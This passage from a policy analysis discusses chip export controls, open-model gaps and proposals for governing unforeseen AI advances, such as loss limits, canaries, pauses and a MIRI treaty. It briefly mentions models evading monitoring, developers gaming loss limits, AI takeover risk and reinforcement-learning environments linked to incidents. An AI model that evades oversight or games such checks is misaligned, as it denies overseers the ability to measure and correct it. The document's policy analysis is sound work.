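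Amodei credited V3 with some real engineering advances, including a more efficient way to store what the model has already read and a mixture-of-experts design that went further than earlier ones. DeepSeek was also the first Chinese company to show the expected fall in costs before anyone else did. He thought R1 was much less interesting, because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

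A commenter on *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that the essay left out R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The team behind a well-known reasoning test considered R1-Zero more important than R1. The commenter asked whether the big laboratories had already known that this training would work, and outsiders still can't tell. DeepSeek made this public knowledge by publishing its method and models. OpenAI had announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model, so the method had stayed secret for about four months.

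### What the episode implied for export controls

People drew opposite conclusions about export controls on chips. Critics of the controls thought DeepSeek had shown that a company with limited access to the best hardware could nearly match its American rivals, and perhaps that scarcity had forced it to become more efficient. If so, the controls were costing American companies sales and achieving little. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case against the controls for years, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

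Amodei thought DeepSeek made export controls more important. He argued that when a new method halves the cost of training, companies spend as much as before or more, because a better model is worth so much to them. On this view, a Chinese company with excellent engineers would make even better use of a million chips than investors had assumed. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, which supports his point about spending.

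Amodei also denied that the controls had failed. He argued that they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade much more easily than $100 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had a mix of H100s, which had been illegal to sell to China since their release; H800s, which were legal until October 2023; and H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the limits and which were still legal when he wrote. He saw this mix as a sign that the rules were working, because without them all the chips would have been H100s.

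The US rule that allowed the H20 also fit one paradigm too closely. Amodei describes the chip as less efficient for training but more efficient for sampling, which means producing a model's output. Training mattered most in 2023, but sampling mattered more in 2025 because reasoning models use a lot of compute for it, both when they practise on problems during reinforcement learning and when they answer users.

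Amodei's forecast about competition has held up less well. He expected the period when several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly, as the leaders spent hundreds of millions and then billions on the new stage. At the end of 2026, Chinese companies are still close behind.

### Export policy up to December 2026

American policy has not followed either lesson consistently. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It then approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The H200s passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

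Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of the chip had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. China was also cautious, and in August it admitted the first H200s case by case, for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips already dominated the home market.

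Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the price implied by Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek, that would buy about 120,000 chips, more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock. The true number is probably lower, because the H200 costs more than the older chips in that stock. In mid-November, while Huang was briefly out of office, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments.

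A Chinese company can get around a ban on buying American chips by renting them in a Malaysian data centre. On 16 November the United States issued a rule meant to prevent this. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify who is using the chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences, because officials consider the risk of diversion there unusually high. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said it wanted the rules on remote access to match those on physical shipments. Reasoning models make controlling remote access more urgent, since a developer can run them in many rented data centres at once.

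Smuggling also continues. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Bills in Congress would require the Commerce Department to track AI chips and let lawmakers review licences for China.

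### The gap between open and closed models

DeepSeek published R1's weights, the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. A rule that covers only a few large companies can confine an ability to them only until a public model matches their best private one.

In January 2025, Amodei compared V3 with American models seven to ten months older. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a delay may matter more than on general benchmarks.

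These estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap has halved, but they make it hard to argue that the controls have left Chinese developers far behind. The true gap is longer than three months, because the leading American companies have better models that they haven't released. A company that is behind can also learn from the leader's published results, or train on its models' answers, so it needs less compute for experiments. This evidence doesn't show what well-enforced controls would have done, since for much of the period Chinese companies could buy the H20, rent chips abroad and get others from smugglers.

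### Why a large stock of chips still matters

The best argument for compute policy is that limiting a developer's compute can delay it even as methods keep improving. If a new method works equally well at any scale, the developer with more compute keeps its lead. Suppose one developer can use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for a training run and another only 10<sup>25</sup>. The larger one still reaches each new ability first, and if the smaller one can't get more chips, it has to wait until better methods make up the factor of 100. That takes about four years if methods become three times as efficient each year, and two years if they become ten times as efficient. A government can use that time to test the new ability and prepare defences.

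Reasoning models strengthen the argument in one respect. When ability depended mostly on pretraining, developers largely needed compute once, to train the model. Now the owner of ten times as many chips can also run ten times as many copies, or use more compute on each problem, for as long as the chips last. The same chips run the experiments that lead to better methods. A country with few chips could download an excellent model and still be unable to run it at the scale needed to transform its economy, army or research.

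This defence works better for export controls than for thresholds. The companies with the most chips still build the best models, but Anthropic's figures show that they may not need a single enormous training run. Compute therefore now identifies the leading developers more reliably than it identifies the models that need watching. Several proposals for replacing the trigger are based on that difference.

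The two to four years also depend on the developer with more chips keeping its model private. If a company with a large budget publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, people with a hundredth of its compute get the ability at once and need only enough chips to run the model. Getting those chips is a small obstacle for someone who needs a single answer, though still a serious one for anyone who wants to run a million copies.

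## How can plans allow for an advance that nobody foresees?

Nobody can write a rule for a method that doesn't exist yet, but planners can watch for the steps that tend to precede a large advance, tie limits to what AI systems can do, restrict the research that might produce a new method, or prepare for several kinds of AI at once. Researchers and companies have proposed versions of all four, mostly since late 2025. The proposals that would cover the widest range of surprises would also interfere most with ordinary research, and governments are furthest from adopting them.

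### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses "canary" to mean a milestone in AI that would make many other advances possible, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Cremer and Whittlestone were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when advances will happen, because the questions are often ambiguous, the respondents have no training in forecasting, and the answers don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. They also criticized projects that track AI progress for collecting many measurements without working out which ones matter most.

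Their method starts with an event that planners want to prepare for, such as a research breakthrough. Experts list the milestones on the way to it and draw an arrow from each milestone to any others it would help researchers reach. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries. To take an invented example, an AI that runs a laboratory might need to learn from a few examples, remember what it did months ago, plan experiments and operate equipment. If learning from a few examples would make the other three much easier, planners should watch for that first.

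The method assumes that some abilities unlock others. Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of training many-layered neural networks, which led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. They want the warnings to give the public time to take part in decisions, for instance through citizen juries, before a technology is in use. An earlier paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), reported a first trial of the method, which they still called a prototype in 2021.

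Researchers showed in 2022 that language models do much better when they write out their working, and OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in 2024. Someone who had linked these two milestones on a graph would have had about two years' warning. But experts can link only milestones they have thought of, so the graph is likely to omit an entirely new paradigm. Many people knew the parts of the transformer for years, for example, and still overlooked the combination.

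The more often a canary gives false alarms, the less it should change a forecast. Suppose a planner gives a 20 percent chance to a new paradigm within three years. The canary is a milestone that would come first in 60 percent of cases where the paradigm is coming, but would also appear in 20 percent of cases where it isn't. Seeing the milestone triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the chance to 43 percent. Not seeing it lowers the chance only to 11 percent, so a planner who relaxed could still be surprised.

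A public map of canaries, the milestones that warn of a larger advance, also shows everyone which research would enable the most progress. The discovery of fission was a very clear canary, and Germany had a secret nuclear project within about four months of the news. A company that reaches a milestone in private may keep it secret.

### A common limit on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that doesn't require anyone to guess the next method. He wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. In Kaplan's description, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

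A limit on loss covers better methods as well as more chips. For example, a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's test would stop the company's next base model whether the company had used ten times the compute or a better design. A compute threshold would apply only in the first case. A METR employee, speaking personally, said that loss was a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes both this employee and Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, who called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, so the choice of limit would matter soon.

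Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed the proposal and uses loss himself to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his reasons. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also game the limit easily by changing the training to raise the loss without weakening the model.

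Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practises, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another point from Kaplan's post, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Abilities might then jump as soon as the limit moved.

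The objection about reinforcement learning defeats a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also proposed other measurements. Gaming is a harder problem. A common limit needs one body of test text that no developer has trained on, so somebody outside the companies would have to keep the text secret and run the tests. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Measuring loss per character would correct for much of this, but it wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately making its model score badly. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine at first if only models from the same family can be compared. That is enough for tracking progress, but not for a limit that rivals have to trust.

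A new paradigm might also have no pretraining loss to measure. A system that learned from experience, as people do, could become very capable and still be bad at predicting OpenAI's code.

### Limits on ability and on AI's role in research

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measures of ability have worked well for at least one unexpected advance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in that period. A limit based on the index would have responded to reasoning models even if nobody had foreseen them when setting it.

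Companies already use ability as a trigger in their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. To test for this ability, they can ask one group of novices to carry out a simulated series of steps with the model's help and another group to do so without it, then compare the results. The test works for a model of any design, but somebody has to foresee the danger. It also needs a finished model, which the company may already have been using internally for weeks.

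In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four options for American law, which they had spent most of a week working out:

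| Option | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving their best models, for instance by using all their compute to serve customers |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70 percent serves outside users and 25 percent goes to safety work, with code and results published |
| Cap on AI used for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help to develop AI |
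| Maximum risk | Independent assessors estimate the danger, and a company must stay below, say, 1 percent existential risk per month |

The proposed split would leave 5 percent of a company's compute for private research and training. That would slow any method that needs huge runs, but a company with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year would still have 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than twice what it took to train GPT-4, so a method that needs little compute would fit easily. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because having to publish the safety work would discourage companies from using its compute to gain an advantage. One drawback is that publication might give everyone useful training methods found in that work, although Lifland and colleagues allow limited exceptions to publication.

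The nine-month rule addresses a different danger, that one breakthrough will help produce the next before anyone has examined the first. According to 凤凰网科技, Dario Amodei has similarly proposed that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using its frontier-advancing internal models to build stronger AI. Under either proposal, people and older models could continue the research.

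Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best option if a government could run it well. It would let companies advance quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and would reward them for agreeing on a method that was safer but ten times less efficient. Their example limit of 1 percent a month is less strict than it sounds, because it adds up to about 11 percent a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>), close to the level at which Paul Christiano called the present situation dire. The risk assessments would also be subjective, and Lifland and colleagues admit that this makes the limit more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

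### A treaty that covers ideas

The proposals above let research continue in some form. The treaty drafted for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop much of it, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

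The proposed limits on training are strict; DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the maximum compute. Scher and colleagues still think a cap on compute would fail without a ban on some research. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>22</sup> after a little more than four years. Developers could then reach it without asking permission, and eventually they could do so on ordinary computers.

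Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden progress than gradual progress, because the coalition could at least see from gradual improvement that its limits were becoming too loose, while an idea on the scale of the transformer might arrive with little warning. They also concede that their agreement "would not be robust" to a paradigm other than deep learning, because it would probably need much less compute. The research restrictions could expand to cover other paradigms that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

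Ideas are harder to inspect than chips, so Scher and colleagues rely partly on there being few people able to do this research. They put the number at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden work. This check is the most promising, because a secret idea isn't of much use until it is used in a training run, but it doesn't apply to runs too small to need approval.

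The treaty proposal acknowledges that such an agreement would mean giving up useful abilities and America's lead in AI, could expose secrets during inspections, and would create some powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. It argues that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could become unchallengeable. It also accepts that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to such a treaty.

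### Christiano's pause

In his November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano argued for a narrower restriction, under which the leading laboratories would pause further algorithmic progress until they could protect their models' weights and research secrets. He fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that the laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Mowshowitz summarizes the proposal more broadly, as a pause until both security and alignment are ready.

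Christiano's argument depends on whether a company improves its security before or after it makes a breakthrough. If it waits until afterwards, a thief can take the method in the meantime, and the company can't undo the theft by promising to be cautious later. A rival with the method can train more models, rather than only use the one whose weights it stole.

Outsiders would find it difficult to verify a pause in algorithmic progress, partly because much of the work on faster code, better data and more stable training serves both safety and ability. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report to avoid helping competitors. An inspector would need to see the kind of information that the pause is meant to keep secret. A few trusted inspectors could handle this, but each additional one raises the risk of a leak.

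Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI's abilities more gradually so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But in a second essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

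In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that a pause on AI research should begin as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

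In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) responds to the fear that a halt would become permanent. She argues that if AI is so beneficial, people are unlikely to forget about it, so the chance of an extremely long halt is low. Her argument doesn't address the people who would die during a shorter delay. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. By a rough calculation, even if AI could have prevented all those deaths, a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

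That threshold is low for someone who accepts Christiano's estimates, though he was estimating the risk of a takeover, which people might survive. It is harder to tell whether a pause would lower the risk at all. It would if the laboratories used the time to fix their security and others stopped too, but it might raise the risk if a less careful developer caught up. Another objection came up in the November discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil on Patel's podcast, that if a pause began now, people would not yet understand what was at stake. Public support might then run out before the most dangerous period.

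### Spreading safety research across paradigms

A hedge doesn't try to prevent or detect a breakthrough. It aims to have some safety research ready if AI turns out to work differently from today's models. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the first really dangerous AI will resemble current models, and a 20 percent chance that it will belong to one other known paradigm. Early research on a subject usually achieves more per person than later research, so let the benefit grow with the square root of the number of researchers. With n researchers on current models and m on the alternative, the expected benefit is

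0.8 × √n + 0.2 × √m

For a field of 100 people, the best split is about 94 on current models and 6 on the other paradigm. If current models win, as is likelier, the field loses 3 percent of the benefit it would have had with everyone working on them. If the other paradigm wins, the field gets 24 percent of what it could have achieved with everyone working on that one, instead of nothing. The square-root assumption is only an illustration, but under any similar assumption a small hedge gives up little, and the first few people assigned to it add the most benefit.

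The calculation changes if nobody knows what the alternative is. If the 20 percent is divided equally among ten possible designs, each deserves about a sixteenth of one researcher, which is too little to be useful. Hedging on particular designs therefore makes sense only when there is a definite candidate, such as the brain-like learning algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects. Otherwise, it is better to work on measures that don't depend on the design, such as computer security, independent testing and the legal power to halt a project.

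An alternative is to research general principles, though MIRI's early work of this kind did not apply well to neural networks. Christiano's work on learning from human feedback applied much better to new systems, perhaps because he and his colleagues had tested it on real ones. Some current methods may transfer less well. For example, plans that rely on reading a model's written reasoning would work less well if models stopped reasoning in text.

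### Three cases

We can compare the proposals by imagining three futures. In the first, a small team finds a method that needs little compute, as Byrnes expects. In the second, a large laboratory finds one that works well only with enormous amounts of compute, and keeps it secret. In the third, nobody has a major new idea for ten years, though scaling and small improvements continue.

| Proposal | Cheap method, small team | Scale-hungry method, secret laboratory | No breakthrough for ten years |
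|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Some warning if the team publishes its early results | No warning unless the company or an inspector reports it | Costs little, but people may stop watching |
| Common limit on loss | No effect if the team never joined or its system doesn't predict text | Works if the method improves pretraining and the company reports honestly | Works fairly well, since the methods stay familiar |
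| Limits on ability | Work only if someone tests the system | Work if outsiders can test unreleased models | Take effect only when models reach them |
| Minimum shares of compute | No effect | Slow the large runs that the method needs | Slow useful progress every year |
| Nine-month rule for AI researchers | Little effect | Delays the next advance, but not this one | Causes a moderate, lasting delay |
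| MIRI's treaty | Chip limits miss it; the research ban might not | Bans the training run | Gives up the most benefits |
| Christiano's pause | No effect, and the team gains time to catch up | Prevents the discovery if inspectors can enforce it | Costs depend on how long better security takes |
| Hedged safety research | Helps if someone studied a similar method | Helps little, since the method probably extends current ones | Wastes a small part of the effort |

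The hardest advance to plan for is a method that needs little compute. Byrnes guesses that a run would take about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. MIRI's treaty requires approval for a run of that size, but a team could do it without breaking the treaty's limit on hardware. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so they would finish in about a month. Inspectors who counted chips would see nothing unusual. The coalition would need a tip from someone who knew about the research, and Byrnes expects that the key ideas may already be public by then.

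A secret method in a large laboratory is easier to plan for, because governments know where such laboratories are. Most of the proposals could work here if outsiders had the right to test unreleased models and see how the company used its compute. The company's own reports wouldn't be enough, since in this scenario it is hiding something. The method also shows its full value only in a large run, which helps inspectors.

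Strict rules would be harder to defend after ten years without a breakthrough. That outcome is plausible, since Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Small improvements would still weaken limits on compute, but nobody knows how fast. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, one chip could complete in less than ten hours a run that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If efficiency rose only 20-fold over the same period, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate it did for very small runs in the past, the run would still need 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and MIRI's treaty would still require approval for it.

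A government that acted early would also have to decide when to stop. Inspectors could check the condition on Christiano's pause fairly directly, by hiring experts to try to steal a model. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest are much harder to meet. They include a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years and wide agreement, reached without building a superintelligence, that the field's methods would work on one.
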